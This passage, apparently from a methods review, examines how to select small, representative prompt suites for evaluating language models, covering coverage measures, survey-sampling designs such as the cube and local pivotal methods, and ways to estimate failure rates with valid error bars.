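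Rating a question takes 16 model calls, while item response theory involves running about 300 source models on every question. A version that uses less compute trains a small network to predict the ratings from a language model's internal representation of the question. This network rated all 28,659 questions of a public leaderboard in under 20 minutes.

The table gives average errors on that leaderboard in percentage points. The random samples were stratified by benchmark.

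| Share of questions tested | Random | Item response theory | Ratings | Predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (71 questions) | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1% (287 questions) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Ratings clearly helped only with the smallest suite. They did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where they lowered the error from 5.3 to 3.5 points with 1 percent of the questions. Some of that gain came from the estimator, since the error was 4.2 points with the cluster-weighted average alone. With 2 percent of the questions, that average alone did no better than random choice.

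Ratings let an evaluator see that a suite has no questions demanding much logical reasoning, which is much harder to see in an embedding. But a fixed scale can give different questions identical features, and therefore identical predictions. Only 52.3 percent of GSM8K's questions had a unique set of ratings, compared with at least 84 percent on the leaderboard's other benchmarks. Bean and colleagues caution that the ratings may be less useful within a single subject. Because the ratings measure how demanding a task is, a harmless chemistry question and a dangerous one could get the same ratings.

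### Activations as features

Activations come from inside a model, so they may be more closely tied to its behaviour than the text is. *EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) records which neurons contribute most to a model's answer to each question, then greedily adds the question that activates the most neurons not yet covered. The number of neurons covered is a submodular objective, so the greedy algorithm's 63 percent guarantee applies.

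The activations come from one "indicator" model, and the suite is then used to evaluate other models. The next table shows how the average error across 17 evaluated models, in percentage points, changes with the choice of indicator.

| Source of the suite | MMLU, 2,082 questions | GSM8K, 446 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Activations of Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 1.99 |
| Activations of Qwen2.5-7B | 10.85 | 2.32 |
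| Activations of Qwen1.5-7B | 9.41 | 1.09 |

On MMLU, switching the indicator from Llama to Qwen2.5 made the error more than ten times as large. Wang and colleagues explain that some of the questions chosen with the Qwen models were relatively easy. They care mainly about ranking models, and the Llama-based suites did that slightly better than random ones. But an evaluator who wants a failure rate needs the absolute score, and no indicator produced a suite that estimated it better than a random suite did.

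Activation coverage was also a poor guide to which suites predict scores well. The 100 MMLU questions in *tinyBenchmarks* include 46 of MMLU's 57 subjects and activate about 10 percent of the neurons that the full benchmark does. Their average error in predicting scores was 2.95 points, compared with 3.45 for an activation-based suite of the same size and 3.59 for a random one.

Part of the explanation is that the number of activated neurons in the study did not differ significantly between questions the indicator model answered correctly and questions it got wrong. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps the selection independent of performance. It also means that the number of activated neurons is little help in predicting failure, though knowing which neurons were activated might still help.

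*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses activation features that are easier to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of "concepts", only a few of which are active at once. Another language model labels each concept from examples of text that activate it strongly. Running the autoencoder adds only a few percent to the compute needed to run an 8-billion-parameter model. The labels would let an evaluator see which concepts a suite lacks, but not whether those concepts predict failures.

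### Neuron coverage and defects

Software engineers have long reported *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed an equivalent for neural networks, *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. It argued that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how comprehensive a test set is, because a handful of inputs can run most of a network's code, whereas the 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits covered only 58 to 84 percent of the neurons in three small networks.

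Later studies checked whether test suites with higher neuron coverage find more defects. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) generated 2,095 suites for eight image-processing networks, using attacks modified to activate more neurons. Of 64 correlations between coverage and attack success, only two were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. This is evidence against generating inputs to raise coverage, but it is less relevant to choosing real inputs from a pool. However, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), which compared subsets of existing inputs, also found few significant correlations between coverage and faults.

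Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended this work to language models, from BERT to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They altered test inputs and found that alterations that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than those that didn't, so most of the added coverage came from the inputs being new. Coverage was a better measure of diversity. In 26 of 33 configurations it rose as inputs became more spread out, and in 30 of 33 it rose as their categories became more balanced. Ren and colleagues conclude that coverage can help assess simple kinds of diversity but does little to reveal errors.

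Better criteria may exist. *LeCov* (2024) argues that older criteria are inadequate for language models because they ignore how activations change as a model writes its answer. It proposes counting neurons that activate during at least one step, or during more than a set number of steps. Ren and colleagues did not test these criteria. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* reports that a leading newer criterion, based on correlations between neurons, can violate two basic principles: adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests should not matter.

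### When a suite reproduces scores but not content

A suite can reproduce benchmark scores without covering the benchmark's content. Li and Xiong (2025), in *Towards Optimal Evaluation Efficiency for Large Language Models*, examined this with suites chosen using past models' scores. One method clustered questions by which models had answered them correctly. Another, simulated annealing, repeatedly swapped questions to bring past models' scores on the suite closer to their scores on the full benchmark. Li and Xiong then measured the Wasserstein distance between each suite and all of MMLU in a text-embedding space.

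Random suites were closest to the full benchmark at five of the six sizes. With 40 percent of the questions, the distance was 0.734 for random choice, 0.736 for annealing and 0.790 for clustering. Suites optimised for scores therefore matched the benchmark's content almost as well as random ones here, while suites clustered by responses matched it somewhat less well. The published distances have no error bars, so the small gap between random choice and annealing may be due to chance.

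An advantage of random sampling is that it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of features. On average, a random sample matches the pool on every feature, including those nobody has measured. A group that makes up 10 percent of the pool will usually get between 12 and 28 of 200 random tests, whether or not the evaluator knows the group exists.

#### An independent set that selects a cluster

Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent and Distinctive*, tried to choose varied suites using six text-embedding models. They treat prompts as points in a graph, with lines joining some pairs, and look for the largest *independent set*, a set of points with no lines between them. If the lines join similar prompts, choosing this set would remove near-duplicates.

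However, the published rule joins two prompts when their distance is *at least* a threshold θ. Any two prompts in an independent set are then less than θ apart, so the method selects a large cluster of similar prompts instead of a varied set. The experiments did follow this rule, since the reported average suite size grew from 70 prompts to 593 as θ rose from the 10th to the 95th percentile of distances. If the rule had joined similar prompts, a higher threshold would have joined more pairs and made the suites smaller.

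Even so, the suites ranked 66 models much as the full benchmarks did. The average rank correlation was 0.905 at the lowest threshold and 0.992 at the 80th percentile, where suites averaged 429 prompts. The three larger embedding models gave correlations of 0.969 to 0.983, and the three smaller ones gave 0.951 to 0.964. The main results don't compare these suites with random suites of the same size, and random selection can also give high correlations. In the *EffiEval* experiments, 100 random MMLU questions gave a rank correlation of 0.957 across 17 models.

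Kjorvezir and colleagues argue that a low correlation with the full benchmark can be desirable, because it may mean that the suite has corrected an imbalance in the benchmark. But if high and low correlations both count in a suite's favour, the correlation can't be used to test coverage. They also found that repeated runs of the algorithm with different random seeds ranked the models almost identically. This shows that the selection is reproducible, but every run could still have chosen prompts from the same narrow cluster.

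### Testing a claim of coverage

Coverage under a feature map φ supports conclusions about failure rates only if φ helps predict f. An evaluator can check this by setting aside some graded prompts, predicting their scores from the others, and calculating

R² = 1 − Σ (sᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))² / Σ (sᵢ − s̄)², summed over the prompts set aside,

where f̂ is the prediction and s̄ is the average score. Even perfect predictions of f can't explain the randomness in the answers. With one 0-or-1 score per prompt, the highest R² to expect is

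Var[f(x)] / (Var[f(x)] + E[f(x)(1 − f(x))]).

In the tools example, the limit on R² is only 0.12, so an R² of 0.10 would be excellent. With ten answers per prompt, the limit rises to 0.59. Topic labels would have an R² of about zero in either case.

To check whether a small R² could be luck, the evaluator can shuffle the feature vectors among the prompts and repeat the whole analysis, including any tuning. If the features are irrelevant, the real result has a 1 percent chance of ranking in the top ten when compared with 999 shuffled results. Shuffling can also show whether the features help with selection. They don't if suites chosen with the real features estimate older models' scores no better than suites chosen with shuffled ones. This check is worthwhile because, in CELEUS's test of Cer-Eval, the algorithm found apparently good groups in embeddings that contained no information about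 failure.

Another check is to divide the untested prompts into a half near the suite and a half far from it, test a random sample from each, and compare the failure rates with the predictions. If the predictions are good in the near half and poor in the far half, distance is informative and the suite needs more prompts in the gaps. If they are equally poor in both halves, φ is probably leaving out something that causes failures. In the tools example, with an embedding that reflects only topic, the failure rate predicted from the suite of short chats would be 1 percent, but about 3 percent of the fresh tests in each half would fail. This check needs many tests, because with 100 in each half and a failure rate of 3 percent, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

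The evaluator can also measure the same suite under several feature maps without running any more tests. Distances in different maps have different scales, so the evaluator should compare the suite with, say, 1,000 random suites of the same size in each map. The suite of short chats would match the pool's topics better than nearly all of the random suites and match its tool access worse than all of them. The maps should capture different kinds of features, because six text-embedding models may give similar results just because they all depend on vocabulary, which would be little evidence about coverage of conversation length or tools.

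Two hundred tests of a safe model may yield only about six failures, too few to judge whether features as complex as a text embedding predict failure. Older models that have already answered every prompt in the pool provide far more data for this. But features that predicted the older models' failures may not predict a new kind of failure in the next model, so some of that model's test prompts should be drawn at random from the whole pool.

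## Can one suite both spread over the prompts and give valid estimates?

An evaluator can draw prompts at random and still spread them over the pool. A valid estimate requires only that every prompt has a known, positive chance of selection. The draws don't have to be independent, so a survey design can keep two near-identical prompts from both entering the suite without changing either one's chance of selection.

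Stratified sampling does this coarsely by fixing how many tests each group gets. Survey statisticians have extended the idea to features that don't form clear groups.

### Matching the pool's averages

A suite is *balanced* on a set of features if its weighted feature averages equal the pool's:

(1/N) Σ φ(xᵢ)/πᵢ over the suite = (1/N) Σ φ(xᵢ) over the pool.

If f were exactly linear in these features, any balanced suite would give the pool's average failure rate, apart from noise in the answers. The *cube method*, which Deville and Tillé (2004) introduced in *Efficient balanced sampling*, draws nearly balanced suites at random:

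1. Start with the list of all N inclusion probabilities.
2. Find a way to raise some of them and lower others that keeps the balancing equation true.
3. Make this change, or its reverse, until some probability reaches 0 or 1. Choose between the two at random, with odds that leave every prompt's expected probability unchanged.
4. Repeat until no such change exists. At most d prompts are then undecided, where d is the number of balancing features. Settle these at random, disturbing the balance as little as possible.

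With n tests balanced on d features, the remaining imbalance is at most of order d/n, compared with 1/√n for simple random sampling. As a rough guide, for 200 tests, d/n is smaller only if there are fewer than about 14 features, although Deville and Tillé call the d/n bound conservative. An evaluator would therefore have to compress a text embedding to a few numbers before balancing on it.

In one example, the sample contains 25 of 100 units, which are numbered from 1 to 100. The standard error of the average number is 1.17 for balanced samples and 5.02 for simple random ones. Gains on other quantities vary widely. In a simulation with data on municipalities, balancing on four variables cut the squared error for eight other variables to between 15 and 91 percent of its value without balancing.

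The cube method also handles overlapping groups. Six topics, two tool settings and five length bands make 60 combinations, some probably too rare to get a test. The evaluator can instead balance on each of the 13 labels separately.

### Making nearby prompts compete

A suite can match the pool's averages and still be poorly spread. In the earlier example with topic sensitivity running from −1 to 1, a suite with half its tests at each end matches the pool's average but contains no borderline requests. The *local pivotal method*, from *Spatially Balanced Sampling through the Pivotal Method* (Grafström, Lundström and Schelin, 2012), spreads the suite by making a prompt less likely to be selected when a nearby one is.

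Suppose two paraphrases of the same request have inclusion probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. Their sum, 0.5, is less than 1, so one prompt's probability becomes 0.5 and the other's becomes 0. The first prompt gets the 0.5 with probability 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent, and the second with probability 60 percent. The first prompt's expected inclusion probability is still 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the second's is still 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

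The winner is later paired with another neighbour, which has a probability of, say, 0.7. Their probabilities sum to 1.2, so one of the two enters the suite and the other is left with a probability of 0.2. *Variance Estimation Under Local Pivotal Methods* (Greene and Dasgupta, 2026) gives the rule for choosing between them, under which the first-round winner enters with probability (1 − 0.7)/(2 − 1.2), or 37.5 percent. Its expected probability is 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as before this pairing.

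No step changes any prompt's expected probability, and every prompt ends at 0 or 1, so its chance of ending at 1 equals the probability it started with. Dividing each score by that probability gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's failure rate, whatever features define "nearby".

With 200 tests from a pool of 10,000 prompts, each prompt might start with a 0.02 probability of selection. Selecting one prompt then uses up the combined probability of about 50 prompts, most of them close together, so the suite rarely contains near-duplicates.

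Poor features do limited harm, because any version of pivotal sampling is more efficient than independent draws with replacement at the same probabilities, as Chauvet and Ruiz-Gazen (2016) prove in *A comparison of pivotal sampling and unequal probability sampling with replacement*. But even with good features, spreading the tests can't reduce the error from randomness in the answers.

#### Combining the two

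The *local cube method* selects a sample that is both balanced and spread out. It applies the cube method's steps to small clusters of neighbours, each with one more member than there are balancing features (*Probability Sampling Designs*, 2016).

A newer design tries to match the suite's distribution of features to the pool's whole distribution. Robertson, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, measure the mismatch with the *energy distance*. This is twice the average distance between a suite prompt and a pool prompt, minus the average distance within the suite and the average distance within the pool. When inclusion probabilities are unequal, the pool averages weight each prompt by its probability.

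The algorithm starts with many candidate suites. It swaps prompts between pairs of them whenever this lowers the average energy distance, then picks one suite at random. A swap never changes how many suites contain a given prompt, so every prompt keeps its inclusion probability.

Robertson and colleagues bound the variance of the estimate by the expected energy distance, but their bound requires each prompt's score divided by its inclusion probability to vary smoothly with the features. Very unequal probabilities can therefore undo the benefit of spreading, even if the score itself varies smoothly.

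### Why the margin of error is harder to estimate

The variance of a weighted estimate depends on *joint* inclusion probabilities, the chances πᵢⱼ that prompts i and j both enter the suite. The standard estimator for a suite of fixed size is

(1/N²) Σ [(πᵢπⱼ − πᵢⱼ)/πᵢⱼ] · (sᵢ/πᵢ − sⱼ/πⱼ)², summed over pairs in the suite.

The local pivotal method has no usable formula for πᵢⱼ, the probability that a suite includes both prompt i and prompt j. This probability can be zero for close neighbours. No suite then includes both prompts, so the variance estimator misses the contribution from the difference between their scores.

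Greene and Dasgupta compared several ways around this, using samples of 50 from an artificial population of 500 with two features. The variance estimate was 36 percent too large on average when it used each unit's nearest neighbour in the sample, and 86 percent too large with a weighted neighbourhood method. It was 168 percent too large when the joint probabilities were estimated from 500,000 simulated draws, because small errors accumulated over many pairs.

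Their own bootstrap overestimated the variance by only 0.8 percent. It fits a Gaussian process to the sample, simulates a score for every untested unit, and repeatedly redraws samples from this artificial population. The scores in this test were a smooth function of the features plus a little noise. As the noise grew, the bootstrap remained among the best methods, but another of their methods, which treated distant pairs as independent, began to underestimate the variance substantially. Scores of 0 or 1 with few failures are noisy, so this second method would be a risky choice for safety tests.

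One simpler option is to use the formula for a simple random sample, which gives an interval wider than necessary if spreading the prompts has made the estimate more precise. Another is to draw ten independent suites of 20 prompts and calculate the standard error from the differences between their ten estimates. This needs no joint probabilities, but each small suite covers the pool less evenly. Stratified sampling with at least two random prompts per group avoids the problem, because every pair of prompts can then appear together.

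### From an optimal design to inclusion probabilities

Optimal designs give most prompts no chance of selection. Tillé (2018), in *Spatially Balanced Sampling*, calls zero inclusion probabilities a coverage problem. To keep estimates valid, the evaluator has to convert the design into inclusion probabilities that are positive for every prompt.

One way is to use *leverage scores*. A prompt's leverage is

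τ(x) = φ(x)ᵀ(Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹φ(x), with the sum over the pool.

Leverage is high for prompts with unusual features, and the scores add up to d. In *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling*, Shimizu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) make each inclusion probability proportional to leverage, then draw the sample with a pivotal method that pairs up nearby points. In the four-group example, a prompt's leverage is 1 divided by the size of its group, so each group gets 50 tests, the G-optimal allocation.

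Random selection also protects against misspecification. Shimizu and colleagues prove that, whatever the shape of f, a number of tests proportional to d log d + d/ε is enough, with 99 percent probability, to fit a linear model whose squared error over the pool is at most 1 + ε times that of the best linear fit. No deterministic choice of a few prompts can give this guarantee, because all the misfit might be at those prompts. In experiments on differential equations, their method needed up to 50 percent fewer samples than independent leverage sampling.

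#### Mixing the design with P

Leverage can be very low for ordinary prompts, which then get very large weights. To prevent this, the evaluator can mix the design with sampling from P. If the pool represents P, and qᵢ is prompt i's share under the design, the mixed probability is

πᵢ = n · [α/N + (1 − α)qᵢ],

where α is the fraction of the budget that follows P. If any πᵢ exceeds 1, the evaluator sets it to 1 and spreads the excess over other prompts.

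No prompt's weight can then exceed 1/α times its weight in a simple random sample. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) calls the same technique "defensive" importance sampling. With independent draws and rare failures, the cap also limits the estimate's variance to about 1/α times that of a simple random sample, however poor the design. This limit is about twice the simple random sample's variance for α = 0.5 and 20 times for α = 0.05.

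Mixing also preserves much of the design's precision. When the noise is constant, giving half the budget to a G-optimal design keeps the largest normalised variance at or below 2d, because the other half can only add information.

The best α depends on how well the design suits the new model. Wu and colleagues found that 5 percent uniform sampling worked well when they had records of many earlier models. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), a rule that favoured uncertain items worked best with a median of 75 percent uniform sampling. The paper's own rule did not systematically need any.

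Trusting a bad predictor can make estimates much less accurate. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* includes an experiment that estimates Donald Trump's approval rate from survey data with a deliberately distorted predictor, which put the rate at 65 percent when it was actually 30 percent. Choosing respondents by this predictor gave errors 86 percent larger than simple random sampling did. Without good evidence about the new model, α = 0.5 seems a reasonable starting point.

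### Half proportional, half equal

In the four-group example, α = 0.5 means dividing 100 tests among the groups in proportion to traffic and another 100 equally. The first 100 give groups A to D 70, 20, 9 and 1 tests, and the second 100 give each group 25, for totals of 95, 45, 34 and 26.

With the true failure rates, the variance of the overall estimate is

0.7² × 0.0099/95 + 0.2² × 0.0475/45 + 0.09² × 0.09/34 + 0.01² × 0.24/26 ≈ 0.000116.

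Its square root is 1.08 percentage points. The worst group is D, with a standard error of √(0.24/26), or 9.6 points.

| Allocation | Tests in A, B, C, D | Standard error, overall | Standard error, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 140, 40, 18, 2 | 1.16 | 34.6 |
| Neyman | 96, 60, 37, 7 | 1.03 | 18.5 |
| Half proportional, half equal | 95, 45, 34, 26 | 1.08 | 9.6 |
| Equal | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 1.23 | 6.9 |

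(Errors are in percentage points.)

The mixed allocation does better than the proportional one on both measures. It is 0.05 points less precise overall than Neyman allocation, but it nearly halves the error for group D and doesn't require the evaluator to guess the noise levels.

If all four groups were equally noisy, the mixed allocation's overall standard error would be 12 percent larger than under proportional allocation. That increase is still modest, given that group D gets 26 tests instead of two. If all of group D's tests passed, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate would be 10.9 percent with 26 tests and 77.6 percent with two.

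The evaluator can also spread the tests within each group by running the local pivotal method on text embeddings. Every prompt in group A would start with a selection probability of 95/7,000, and every prompt in group D with 26/100. The number of tests in each group stays the same, but the evaluator then needs one of the variance methods for spread samples to compute the interval.

### Building the suite

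1. Fix the target quantity before testing, along with the largest acceptable error. An evaluator who needs only the overall rate can use a proportional or Neyman allocation. One who also needs group rates, or predictions for individual prompts, has a reason to mix.
2. Audit the features by checking whether they predict older models' failures. Record facts that the text omits, such as tool access.
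3. Choose the inclusion probabilities. Start from the design that suits the target, mix it with P, and check the largest weight.
4. Draw the suite once, with a method that fixes its size. Selecting each prompt by an independent coin flip with probability 0.02 would give 200 prompts on average but often 14 more or fewer. *Balanced and Spatially Balanced Sampling* (Grafström, Lisic and Prentius, 2024) documents free software for the cube, local pivotal and local cube methods. Redrawing until the suite looks representative changes the inclusion probabilities, so the usual weights would no longer be right.
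5. Reserve some random prompts to check the fitted model's predictions. In the mixed allocation, the 100 proportional tests can do this if the evaluator draws them separately and fits the model only to the other 100. At a failure rate of 3 percent, the reserve's own estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the check will catch only large errors in the average prediction. All 200 scores can still go into the stratified estimate of the overall rate.
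6. Report enough for someone else to judge the claim of coverage:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Pool | Source, dates, size, and the kinds of traffic it leaves out |
| Features | How the evaluator computed and scaled them, and how well they predicted failures |
| Probabilities | Every πᵢ, the value of α, the largest weight, the drawing method and the random seed |
| Untested regions | Prompts with no chance of selection, and groups or distant parts of the pool that got few or no tests |

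The interval for the overall rate allows for prompts that could have entered the suite but didn't. It doesn't cover prompts that had no chance of selection, so the evaluator should list those separately.

An evaluator with an easily obtained prediction for every prompt can also group prompts by how the predictions are likely to err. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) studies estimates that correct such predictions using a hand-scored sample. It shows that strata help most when they group items on which the predictions err in the same direction, whether or not the outcomes are similar. For example, if an automatic grader misses failures mainly in long conversations, length is a good basis for strata.

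### Which steps have been tested on language models

Experiments on language models support stratified sampling and, when there are records of earlier models, sampling with unequal probabilities and a correction. Wu and colleagues' method comes closest to the whole procedure. Early in a test, it favours questions whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about the average score, as a c-optimal design would, by giving them higher selection probabilities.

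With complete records of 2,200 earlier models, this method gave intervals as narrow as uniform sampling would with four to five times as many questions. Across 2,200 newer models, the intervals contained the true score close to the intended 95 percent of the time. When the method used information from another benchmark because the target benchmark had no records of its own, the gain was at most 1.32-fold. Wu and colleagues expect no gain over uniform sampling when an evaluator has no useful side information.

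The cube method, the local pivotal method and energy-distance sampling come from survey statistics, and leverage sampling comes from numerical computing. The studies described here applied these methods to municipalities, artificial populations and differential equations rather than prompts. The calculation for the half-and-half allocation uses invented failure rates.

Testing these designs on language models would take little computation, because many benchmarks already have full results for older models. An evaluator could draw 1,000 suites of 200 prompts with each design, calculate an estimate and interval from each suite, and count how often the interval contains the known score. The local pivotal method is worth using for a new model only if its estimates for older models vary less than those from a stratified sample of the same size.
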